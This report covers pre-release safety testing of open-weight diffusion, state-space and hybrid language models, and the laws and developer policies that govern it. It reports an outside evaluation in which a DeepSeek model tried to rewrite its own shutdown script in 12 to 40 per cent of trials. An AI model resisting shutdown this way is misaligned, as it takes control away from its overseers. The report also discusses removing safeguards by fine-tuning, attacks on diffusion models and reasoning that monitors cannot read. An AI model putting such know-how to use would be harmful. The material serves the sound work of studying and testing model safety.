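# Safety testing before release for open-weight models with new architectures

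## Open weights, model architectures and pre-release testing

A language model consists of a large set of learned numbers, its weights, and a program that uses them to produce text. Many commercial developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in requests. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights so that anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and change it. Most well-known language models, open or closed, are transformers that write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, from left to right. Since 2024, developers have also published weights for models with other designs. Some revise whole blocks of text at once, and others replace most of the transformer's central mechanism, attention, with a running memory. The usual safety tests were developed around left-to-right transformers, and how well they work on these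 newer designs is an open question.

### What changes when the weights are public

The developer of an online service has several chances to correct a mistake. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast this case with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which had over three million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but it could not recall or change the copies people had already downloaded.

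Developers who release open weights lose other controls besides recall. A service can pass every request and answer through a filter, a separate program that blocks harmful material. A developer can ship the same filter with open weights, but users who run the model on their own computers can leave it off. A service can also check who its customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts, but nobody can do this for users who run an open-weight model themselves. Researchers struggle even to find out how widely such a model has spread or what people do with it.

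Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal workings after release. The common form is fine-tuning, a further round of training on a comparatively small set of examples. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards or add harmful skills, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that even fine-tuning with no bad intent can bring harmful behaviour back. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make tampering laborious.

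Open release can still be worthwhile. It lets outsiders do safety research that a closed service would not allow, as happened with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and it spreads control of the technology more widely. But it also makes the period before publication very important. For this reason, Casper and colleagues recommend staged deployment, in which the developer first gives limited access, watches for unexpected uses, and can still change the safeguards or the plan.

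### How an autoregressive transformer writes

An autoregressive model breaks the probability of a text into a chain of next-token predictions. For a text of L tokens,

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_L | x₁, …, x_(L−1)).

At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The sampler (the procedure and settings that turn these probabilities into text) picks one token. The model adds it to the text and repeats the process. Google's *diffusiongemma the developer guide* describes models that work this way as "stuck" with a token once they have generated it.

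Attention layers in a transformer relate tokens to one another by scoring pairs of positions and mixing information according to those scores. A causal mask keeps each position from using information from later positions. Attention gives the model direct access to every earlier token, but the memory needed to generate text grows with the length of the text, and the computation needed for training grows with the square of the length.

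### How a diffusion model writes

A diffusion language model starts from noise and refines it over several passes, working on many positions at once. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) brought this approach to the scale of ordinary language models with LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. In training, they drew a random fraction t between 0 and 1, hid each token of a text with probability t, and taught the model to fill in the hidden tokens. The network is much like other transformers but has no causal mask, so it can use the text to the right of a position as well as the text to the left.

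LLaDA starts generating an answer from a sequence made up entirely of mask tokens. On a pass that takes the noise level from t down to s, the model predicts all the masked tokens, and the sampler masks a fraction s/t of those predictions again, usually the ones with the lowest confidence. With eight tokens and four equal passes, the first pass predicts all eight and masks six again (s/t = 3/4). The second predicts those six and masks four, the third predicts four and masks two, and the last predicts the remaining two.

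DiffusionGemma, which Google released in June 2026, uses random tokens in place of masks. According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the model starts with a "canvas" of 256 random tokens and refines it in at most 48 passes, with an average of about 12. On each pass, the sampler accepts the positions where the model is most certain, up to a fixed limit on their total uncertainty, and replaces the rest with new random tokens. Any position, including an accepted one, can still change on the next pass. Once the canvas is finished, its tokens can no longer change, and the model starts on the next 256.

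The invented trace below shows the difference for the sentence "The ferry leaves harbour at noon", with each word treated as one token. The diffusion columns follow DiffusionGemma's rules, and random tokens are in italics.

| Pass | Left-to-right text | Written tokens that can change | Diffusion canvas | Canvas tokens that can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (nothing yet) | none | *copper nine the under violin soft* | all six |
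| 1 | The | none | The *glass* leaves *orbit* at *seven* | all six |
| 2 | The ferry | none | The train leaves *lamp* at noon | all six |
| 3 | The ferry leaves | none | The train leaves harbour at noon | all six |
| 4 | The ferry leaves harbour | none | The ferry leaves harbour at noon | all six |
| 5 | The ferry leaves harbour at | none | no further change; the sampler stops | none |
| 6 | The ferry leaves harbour at noon | none | (finished) | none |

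After the third pass, the canvas holds a grammatical but slightly odd sentence. Its second word is "train", but "harbour" now appears later in the sentence and makes "ferry" more likely, so the model replaces "train" with "ferry". A left-to-right model has to choose the second word before it generates "harbour". LLaDA falls somewhere between the two. It predicts only positions that are still masked, so if the sampler had kept "train", the word would have stayed. Leaving the most doubtful positions masked for longest helps guard against this.

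Google's report gives a real example of this. The researchers asked both models for the value of 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², with the answer first and the reasoning after. Gemma 4, the autoregressive model from which Google made DiffusionGemma, answered −1, worked through the steps, arrived at −25 and appended a correction. DiffusionGemma also started with −1, but changed it to −15 on the next pass and then to −25 as it developed the reasoning further along the canvas, so the reader saw only the right answer.

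In practice, DiffusionGemma tends to write from left to right, though how strongly depends on the task. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) records when the model's sampler first accepted each position in 600 generations, and scores the order from 0 (no relation to position) to 1 (strictly left to right). Prose, code, mathematics and factual answers scored between 0.43 and 0.60, while JSON, a rigid data format, scored about zero. On most tasks the sampler accepted a dozen or more tokens at once. It also returned accepted tokens to an undecided state 4,524 times, across 380 of the 600 generations.

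The sampler matters a good deal for such models. *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback* (2026) compares rules for choosing which tokens to settle next. On a set of school mathematics problems, rules that settled tokens only at the left-hand edge of the unfinished text scored 3 to 46 percentage points higher, depending on the model, than rules that settled high-confidence tokens anywhere. Settling several tokens per pass instead of one changed accuracy by at most two points. These results are about arithmetic and don't directly measure safety, but they show that identical weights can behave very differently under another sampler, and whoever downloads the weights chooses the sampler.

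### How state-space and hybrid models write

A state-space model leaves the order of writing alone and changes how the model remembers. It carries what it has read in a state of fixed size, which it updates at every token. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, give the update as

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t,

where x_t is the layer's input at the current token and h_t is the state after reading it. A_t governs how much of the old state survives and B_t how the new input enters. A second equation, y_t = C_tᵀ h_t, reads the layer's output from the state.

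In Dao and Gu's Mamba-2, A_t amounts to a single number that the layer recomputes from each token. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a decay factor between 0 and 1 that sets how far back the memory reaches. If it stayed at 0.9, a token's contribution to the state would shrink to about 35 per cent after ten more tokens; at 0.5 it would shrink to a tenth of one per cent. Because the factor depends on the text, the layer can retain some passages and let others fade. Memory use stays constant however long the text is, but everything the layer carries forward has to fit through a state of fixed width, a limit that the survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) describes in terms of matrix rank. An attention layer can therefore look up an early instruction word for word, while a state-space layer has only whatever trace of it remains in the state.

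Hybrids keep a few attention layers for that kind of lookup. In Jamba, from AI21 Labs, four of the 32 layers use attention and the other 28 use Mamba, the predecessor of Mamba-2. Lieber, Lenz and colleagues (2024), in *Jamba*, calculate that its attention memory takes 4 gigabytes at a context of 256,000 tokens, against 32 gigabytes for Mixtral, a comparable transformer. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a similar design for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family, with a few attention layers among mostly Mamba-2 and "mixture-of-experts" layers. A mixture-of-experts layer uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token.

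All these models still write one token at a time, and a written token stays written.

### Which part is new

Jamba and Nemotron have different layers but generate text in the usual order, while LLaDA and DiffusionGemma have ordinary transformer layers but generate text in a different order. People sometimes call the whole group "non-transformer" models, but the label fits badly. Google's engineers can load DiffusionGemma's final weights back into the Gemma 4 program and run them from left to right. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, the model scores 69.1 per cent in diffusion mode and 84.2 per cent in left-to-right mode, against 88.3 per cent for Gemma 4 itself. A testing rule written for "non-transformer" models would not cover DiffusionGemma, and lawyers could dispute whether it covers Jamba, which has four attention layers.

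Attention layers and layers that keep a running state are more closely related than they look. Dao and Gu proved that a large class of state-space layers can be rewritten as a kind of attention that omits the softmax (a normalising step) and adds a mask that weakens the link between distant tokens. This mathematical relationship between layers does not settle whether two trained models fail in the same ways.

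*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) defines "architecture" more usefully, as the entire computation a model performs when it produces text, including repeated denoising passes. By this definition, DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 have different architectures, although they share a transformer. This is the right definition for safety purposes because users receive the output of the whole computation.

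### What a test before release can measure

Developers usually get a model to decline harmful requests through refusal training, in which they train it on examples of requests it should turn down or reward it for turning them down. Safeguards include refusal training, filters and anything else meant to stop harmful use. Testers check safeguards by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the model fail so that the developer learns of weaknesses first. A common score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that end in a harmful answer. If testers send 200 such requests and get 30 harmful answers, the rate is 15 per cent. The rate means little unless readers know which requests testers used, how many times they tried each one, who judged the answers and, especially for a diffusion model, which sampler they used.

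A low rate means that the model, as shipped, refuses under the attacks the testers tried. It does not measure what the model could do if it stopped refusing. To measure that, testers have to remove the safeguards themselves, train the model towards the harm in question and test how capable it becomes. This worst-case capability test suits open-weight models particularly well, because outsiders can do the same on the day of release. The two results can differ widely. A model that refuses nearly everything may be dangerous once someone has tampered with it, while a weak model that refuses nothing may add little to what people can already do with a search engine.

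Monitorability is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its visible reasoning and output. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers scan it for signs of misuse or deception. A new architecture could hide part of that reasoning. One measure of this danger is opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation a model can perform without passing through a state people can read. Engels and colleagues found that DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is up to 28.6 times that of Gemma 4 if nobody can read what the model carries from one pass to the next, and 1.1 times if people can.

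Engels and colleagues favour the lower figure. Between passes, DiffusionGemma carries forward a canvas of tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the likely candidates. When the researchers limited the blend to the eight most likely tokens per position, the model did as well as before on their benchmarks, so the lists seem to carry mostly guesses about words. Monitors also did about as well with DiffusionGemma's reasoning as with Gemma 4's. The result depends on details of how Google built and trained this one model, and the researchers warn that later designs may be more opaque.

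### The open releases so far

Jamba, released in March 2024 with 52 billion parameters, was the first large open-weight model with a new architecture. Lieber and colleagues published it under a permissive licence because they thought the wider community should study the architecture. They warned that it was a base model with no alignment training or moderation mechanism, and that it was unfit for public use in that form. Testing whether it refused harmful requests would therefore have revealed very little. Two months later, Dao and Gu released Mamba-2 models with up to 2.7 billion parameters and no attention layers in the main design.

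NVIDIA has since developed hybrids much further. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), published that December, describes a 31.6-billion-parameter model descended from the company's earlier Nemotron-H. By June 2026 the largest model in the family, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), had 550 billion parameters. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) covers the October release of models with 120 and 30 billion parameters. After completing Super's base model, NVIDIA trained it further, including on safety behaviour, and the company published both the base model and the finished one.

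Among diffusion models, LLaDA appeared in February 2025 and Dream followed the same year. Dream was cheaper to develop because, as *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) notes, its developers fine-tuned it from Qwen2.5, an existing autoregressive model. In December 2025, *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) scaled the LLaDA line to 100 billion parameters. DiffusionGemma, released on 10 June 2026, was also converted from an autoregressive model. Its announcement, *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026), describes it as an experimental model for researchers and developers who need speed. The announcement reports that it runs up to four times as fast as its autoregressive counterpart, but recommends the standard Gemma 4 where quality matters most. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone modify and redistribute the model.

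Jamba's developers saw its new architecture as a reason to publish the model, so that others could find out how it behaves. The novelty could equally be a reason to wait, because others' findings will come after the weights can no longer be recalled. Should developers have to do architecture-specific red-teaming before they release a diffusion, state-space or hybrid model, looking for failures caused by how that kind of model computes or generates text? Or would tests for dangerous capabilities, or open study after release, protect people better for the same effort?

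## What laws, release frameworks and developers require now

Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York decide which language models need safety work mainly by how much computation went into training them. Developers with their own release policies tend to go by what a model can do, or by how it compares with models people can already download. A new architecture doesn't trigger extra testing under either approach. When the rules mention architecture, they usually require the developer to disclose it.

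### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places basic duties on developers of "general-purpose" models and heavier duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do harm on a large scale. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in the heavier category once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria that include its size, training data, benchmark results and number of users, but not its architecture. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu, which collects documents on the Act, gives OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models under the heavier duties in 2025.

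Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks they pose. These duties apply even if the developer publishes the weights. For general-purpose models without systemic risk, a developer who releases a model under a free and open-source licence can skip most of the technical documentation if it publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break these rules.

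The Act leaves the details of testing to a Code of Practice. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary guidance on meeting the Act's requirements. A developer who signs the Code can use it to show compliance, but signing is not conclusive proof.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to complete a risk assessment at least before a model goes on the market. The developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. Every signatory must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. The developer must consider its release plans when designing safeguards, which should withstand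 adversarial pressure, including attempts to remove them by fine-tuning.

Signatories also run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at "trigger points" that they choose and justify in a written framework. Samwald and colleagues give examples of what can define a trigger point: time, training compute, development stage, user access, the computation used to run the model, and affordances, such as the tools the model can use. Architecture is not among the examples, but the list is open, so a developer could decide that its first diffusion model calls for a new round of tests. The computation used to run the model is also relevant, because for a diffusion model it depends on how many passes the sampler makes.

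A signatory reviews its whole framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. One such ground is a material change in how the company develops models, if that change could foreseeably make the risks unacceptable. Another is that safeguards have become, or are likely to become, materially less effective. A switch from left-to-right generation to diffusion could qualify under either. But both depend on what the developer already expects to go wrong. A developer that runs no tests aimed at the new architecture may not foresee how it could fail, and so may never find grounds that would require those tests.

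The Code also lets developers reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is "still appropriate". For example, a developer might fully assess a large left-to-right model and then convert it into a diffusion model, as Google did on a smaller scale with Gemma 4. The conversion probably has little effect on the model's knowledge of pathogens, so those results may still hold, but its refusal rate could change a good deal because both the weights and the sampler are different. The developer first decides which results to keep, and the EU's AI Office can question that decision. The Code's recitals invoke the precautionary principle for risks that can't be fully assessed because there is too little scientific data.

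The Code mentions architecture in one part that affects testing, an appendix that reduces the burden for "similarly safe or safer" models. Such a model poses no more risk than a reference model whose risks the developer already has reason to accept. To qualify, the new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios and score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks. The developer must also know of no difference between the two models that could foreseeably increase the risk. The appendix lists architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safety mitigations among the characteristics that matter for this comparison.

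A new architecture therefore does not disqualify a model by itself. A developer could convert a reference model to diffusion, find that the new model scores lower on every benchmark, and claim the status because it knows of no added danger. It would then not need independent outside evaluators. It also would not have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The exemption from outside evaluation is the Code's weakest point for new architectures, because outside evaluators are the people most likely to find a difference the developer did not know about.

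### The United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Developers must publish a short report on each new or substantially modified frontier model before or when they deploy it, including its intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

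SB 53 requires the largest developers to describe how they assess risk and to follow that description, but it does not prescribe any particular test. The law counts making a model available for others to modify or copy as deployment, so an open-weight release falls under the same rules as an online service. None of these duties depends on architecture. A company that converted a covered model to a diffusion model would struggle to argue that it had not substantially modified it, and would have to produce a new report, though not necessarily do new red-teaming. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, which lets the state regularly reconsider the compute threshold.

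Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, with an agreement to amend it along the lines of SB 53. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it has a 10²⁶ threshold and relies on frameworks that developers write themselves, but it gives them 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California allows 15 days. The bill the legislature first passed would have banned developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed this ban. It would have been the closest thing in either state to a standard that an open-weight model could fail before release.

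At the federal level, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report safety-test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That month, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a second draft of its guidance on the misuse of powerful models, NIST AI 800-1. The guidance is voluntary and covers both open and closed models. It recommends that before releasing a model, developers measure how much it could help someone cause harm. It also recommends that they consider marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible.

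NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI can test an open-weight model without an agreement once the weights are public. In September 2025, it published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models that were already available to download. Users can learn about a model's risks from these tests, but the results come too late to affect the decision to release it.

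### How much training it takes to reach the thresholds

A common estimate of the computation needed to train a model is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token. According to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the version of Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters activates only 3.8 billion of them at a time. This is the version from which Google made DiffusionGemma. If Google trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which is an assumption made for this example, the estimate is

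6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.4 × 10²³ operations.

The table compares this with three legal thresholds. The lowest, from the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, is a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose.

| Threshold (operations) | Where it applies | Threshold divided by the example | Training tokens a model with 3.8 billion active parameters would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU, general-purpose model | 0.3 | 4.4 trillion |
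| 10²⁵ | EU, presumed systemic risk | 29 | 439 trillion |
| 10²⁶ | California and New York | 292 | 4,386 trillion |

The example model is general-purpose under the EU guidelines, so its developer has the basic duties, except those that an open-source licence removes. Its training compute is far below the thresholds above which risk assessment is required. The token count is a guess, but even if the true count were ten times higher, the model would stay below 10²⁵ FLOP.

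Much larger models also fall short of the European threshold. LLaDA2.0, the biggest of the diffusion models described earlier, has 100 billion parameters. Even if it used all of them for every token, training it on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. A hybrid the size of Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion parameters, would cross the threshold on the same number of tokens only if it used more than about a fifth of its parameters for each token.

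The thresholds therefore exclude most experimental architectures, because developers normally try an unproven design at a modest scale first. This is partly deliberate, since compute is a rough guide to capability, and a small model that fails in an unfamiliar way may still be unable to help anyone do serious harm. But developers understand these early models least, and other people build on them. Under a compute threshold, the law applies only once somebody has scaled the design up, and by then the weights, training recipes and samplers of the earlier versions are already in circulation.

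Converting an existing model to diffusion makes the mismatch larger. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Conversion takes much less computation than training from scratch, so a company could replace the model's whole method of generating text and still fall below that threshold. California's rule is stricter on this point because it adds the computation for the original training run to whatever the developer uses for fine-tuning or other material changes. A diffusion model made from a model above 10²⁶ operations would therefore remain above that number.

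### DeepSeek's separate decision on open weights

Company policies can cover models that these laws leave out. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) listed safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the R1 model. DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on 3 December 2026. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), the summary covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The EU's Code requires developers to address these same risks, as well as those from radiological and nuclear weapons.

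DeepSeek offers its models both as an online service and as downloadable weights. Under the policy, each route needs its own approval, so a model approved for the service is not automatically approved for open release, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). For each kind of risk, the company's evaluators assess what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available on that release route reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The safeguards assessment can differ between routes because the service's filters do not come with the weights.

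DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers for each kind of risk. Cheng (2026) gives the most detailed account of the tiers in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, a Chinese-language article for the technology outlet Zhidongxi.

| Tier | How the model compares | What DeepSeek requires before releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest model in a reference set of open-weight models | The standard risk assessment |
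| L2 | Level with or above that model, but below a reference set of frontier models | Analysis against "red lines", strict use of safeguards (preferably ones that still work after release), testing without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the frontier set | Red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

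A model can be behind the frontier overall and still be in a high tier for one risk. If a new DeepSeek model were better at cyberattacks than any open-weight model but mediocre at biology, it would be L2 for cyberattacks and L1 for biology, and DeepSeek could not release the weights until the model had met the L2 conditions. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the committee can also invite outside experts. DeepSeek keeps the staff who run safety evaluations organisationally separate from those who manage releases.

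The accounts differ on which models need testing without guardrails. Cheng lists it as a condition for L2, while Liu and ChinaTechNews report that every model meant for open release must undergo it. A week earlier, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published an outside evaluation that shows why the test is useful. A DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12 per cent of trials with the provider's guardrails in place and in 40 per cent without them.

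Testing without guardrails is less demanding than a worst-case capability test because it removes only the filters around the service, not the model's refusal training. None of the three accounts mentions a worst-case test in DeepSeek's policy.

The comparison with existing open-weight models also has a weakness, because the baseline moves whenever anyone releases a stronger one. A model that is L2 in March could become L1 in April, without any change to the model, because a competitor has released something more dangerous. Each developer can then justify its next release by the last one, and the total risk rises in small steps. DeepSeek partly allows for this by having its evaluators record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal contribution, together with severity, likelihood and uncertainty. But Cheng does not report any fixed limit on the cumulative contribution,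 and notes that it is still unclear how DeepSeek will quantify the safety margin for L3. ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and has not committed to publishing its full analysis of the margin.

DeepSeek has to state a model's architecture in the model card, the document that accompanies each release, along with its size, context length, known limitations and a summary of the evaluation results. Architecture does not affect a model's tier, so an experimental diffusion or state-space model that was weaker than the best open-weight transformers would be in tier L1 and need only the standard assessment. Evaluators might still discover an unusual failure when they test the model's tendencies, but only if their tests suit the way it generates text.

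### Thinking Machines and Google

The American company Thinking Machines Lab published *A Safe Path to Open Weights* in July 2026, after releasing the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The document bases the decision to release a model's weights on two questions. The first, "Is the model safe?", covers what harmful tasks the model can complete, how accessible it is and what happens if someone removes the guardrails. The second, "Is the ecosystem ready?", covers whether other organisations can patch their systems early or catch an attack in progress, and whether defenders have had time to work with models of similar strength.

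The answer depends on the date because of the second question. A company might withhold a model that is good at finding software flaws, then release the same weights a year later, once others have fixed the flaws it could find. In the meantime, it could offer monitored access over the internet, let customers fine-tune the model on the company's servers, or give access to vetted defenders. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that defenders need access to capable models to prepare, but that every increase in access also helps some attackers.

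For Inkling, the company mainly asked whether releasing the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Its own staff tested the models' knowledge and practical skill in weapons and hacking. They also tested how the models handled direct requests for harmful content, misuse involving tools, and harmful prompts paired with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages. The results were similar to those of other open-weight models. Four outside organisations also had early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and cybersecurity, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The company also ran a fine-tuning study to find the models' worst-case capabilities. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

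This is a much fuller assessment than either state law would have required. Like DeepSeek, however, Thinking Machines used existing open-weight models as its baseline, with the same danger of gradual drift. It did not treat a result below the frontier as sufficient, and also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, customisability or accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use. It does not list architecture among the factors it considered, but a developer could assess a new architecture in the same way. DiffusionGemma's speed, for instance, could make some kinds of misuse cheaper even if the model had no new knowledge.

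Google applies its Frontier Safety Framework to Gemma as well as to its closed Gemini models. The framework is organised around levels of dangerous capability. In the first version, from 2024, Google aimed to re-evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. A change of architecture did not by itself require another evaluation. The framework had reached version 3.0 by September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute.

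The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* says that Gemma 4 went through the same safety evaluations as Gemini and that all the testing was done without safety filters, which is the right condition for an open-weight model. The Gemma Team found few violations of Google's content policies at any model size, with text or images as input, and large improvements over Gemma 3. The report does not give violation rates, name the attacks the testers tried, or include a test in which anyone fine-tuned the model for harm. It describes the approach as a balance between development speed and "targeted safety testing". All five models in the report generate text from left to right, so the results apply to DiffusionGemma only to the extent that Gemma 4's safeguards remained after the conversion.

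### What developers have reported

Casper and colleagues searched the documentation of popular open-weight models to see how common tampering tests are among developers. Using download figures from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights, on 15 October 2025, they selected the ten organisations with the most all-time downloads among those that had released a foundation model that year. They chose each organisation's most downloaded model and treated models with shared documentation as one family. For each family, they recorded how much the developer had written about five kinds of safeguard that remain relevant once the weights are public.

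| Model family | Developer | Selecting training data for safety | Tampering tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Paragraph | Dedicated paper |
| Nemotron-Nano | NVIDIA | Paragraph | No mention |
| Granite-3.3 | IBM | Dedicated section | No mention |
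| Phi-4 | Microsoft | Paragraph | No mention |
| EXAONE-Deep | LG AI Research | No mention | No mention |
| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.AI | No mention | No mention |

Only OpenAI reported tampering tests, in a separate study of what gpt-oss could do after harmful fine-tuning. None of the ten developers mentioned the other three safeguards: training a model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages, and tracing copies and modified versions.

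Two of the ten families, LLaDA-8B (a diffusion model) and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano (a hybrid), have unusual architectures. Neither developer mentioned tampering tests, but neither did the developers of seven conventional transformers, so the survey provides no evidence that new architectures get less of this testing. NVIDIA wrote a paragraph about selecting training data for safety, while LLaDA's developers mentioned none of the five safeguards.

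Casper and colleagues caution that a blank may mean only that a developer ran a test without writing about it. Their survey measures how much developers wrote and does not assess the quality of the work. It also excludes separate filter models, which Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have released alongside their language models. The researchers suggest three explanations for the gaps: developers are not using these techniques, they use them but do not document them, or effective techniques do not yet exist. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

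The survey is also more than a year old, and the fine-tuning study of Inkling shows that OpenAI is no longer the only developer to report this kind of test. No law required either company to do so. A developer working on a new architecture at small scale is still largely free to choose whether to run such a test and whether to publish the result.

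## The case for requiring architecture-specific tests

The argument for a requirement begins with safety training, which developers design for models that write from left to right. A model that works differently can accept inputs and pass through internal states that neither this training nor the usual tests cover. Because the developer knows the design best and can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, it should look for the resulting failures before releasing the weights.

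The argument combines points from different researchers, none of whom makes all of it. Most of the argument about refusal training comes from researchers who study the safety of diffusion models. Researchers who want AI reasoning to stay readable make the argument about hidden computation. Only this second group asks developers to check each new design, and neither group has argued for a law requiring it.

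### Refusals and the order of writing

Simple refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, according to earlier research cited in *A2D* (2025), which proposes a safety training method for diffusion models. In an autoregressive model, that can be enough. The probability of an answer splits into two parts:

p(answer | request) = p(opening | request) · p(rest | request, opening).

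Suppose training raises the chance that a model begins its reply to a harmful request with an apology from 5 to 98 per cent, and that the model refuses 99 per cent of the time after such an opening. It then refuses at least 97 per cent of harmful requests, although training has hardly changed how it continues after the first few words. *Where to Start Alignment?* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2026) observes that attackers and defenders of autoregressive models therefore compete over the same few tokens.

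A diffusion model does not necessarily settle the opening of its answer first. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) treats a token's place in the answer and the pass on which the model settles it as two separate influences on safety. A model that settles a 128-token answer four tokens at a time can do so in about 10¹⁷¹ different orders, while an autoregressive model has only one. Diffusion models use only a tiny fraction of these orders because they tend to work roughly from left to right, as Xie and colleagues also found, but a user can change the order by changing the sampler.

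The two groups disagree about which parts of a diffusion model's answer matter most for safety. Until someone settles this, a developer can't safely assume that what works for left-to-right models will also work for diffusion models.

### What the usual tests leave out

Diffusion models also accept kinds of input that autoregressive models do not. *The Devil Behind the Mask* (Wen, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing safety training failed on such inputs, with an attack success rate of up to 100 per cent on one model under a keyword-based score. The paper calls for rethinking safety training for diffusion models, and its 2025 version argues that techniques carried over from autoregressive models are not enough.

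A larger test of the usual kind would not find this problem. If testers send a diffusion model 1,000 ordinary harmful requests and get 20 harmful answers, they measure a rate of 2 per cent. Another kind of input might succeed 80 per cent of the time, but testers who don't know it exists could send 10,000 more ordinary requests and still measure about 2 per cent.

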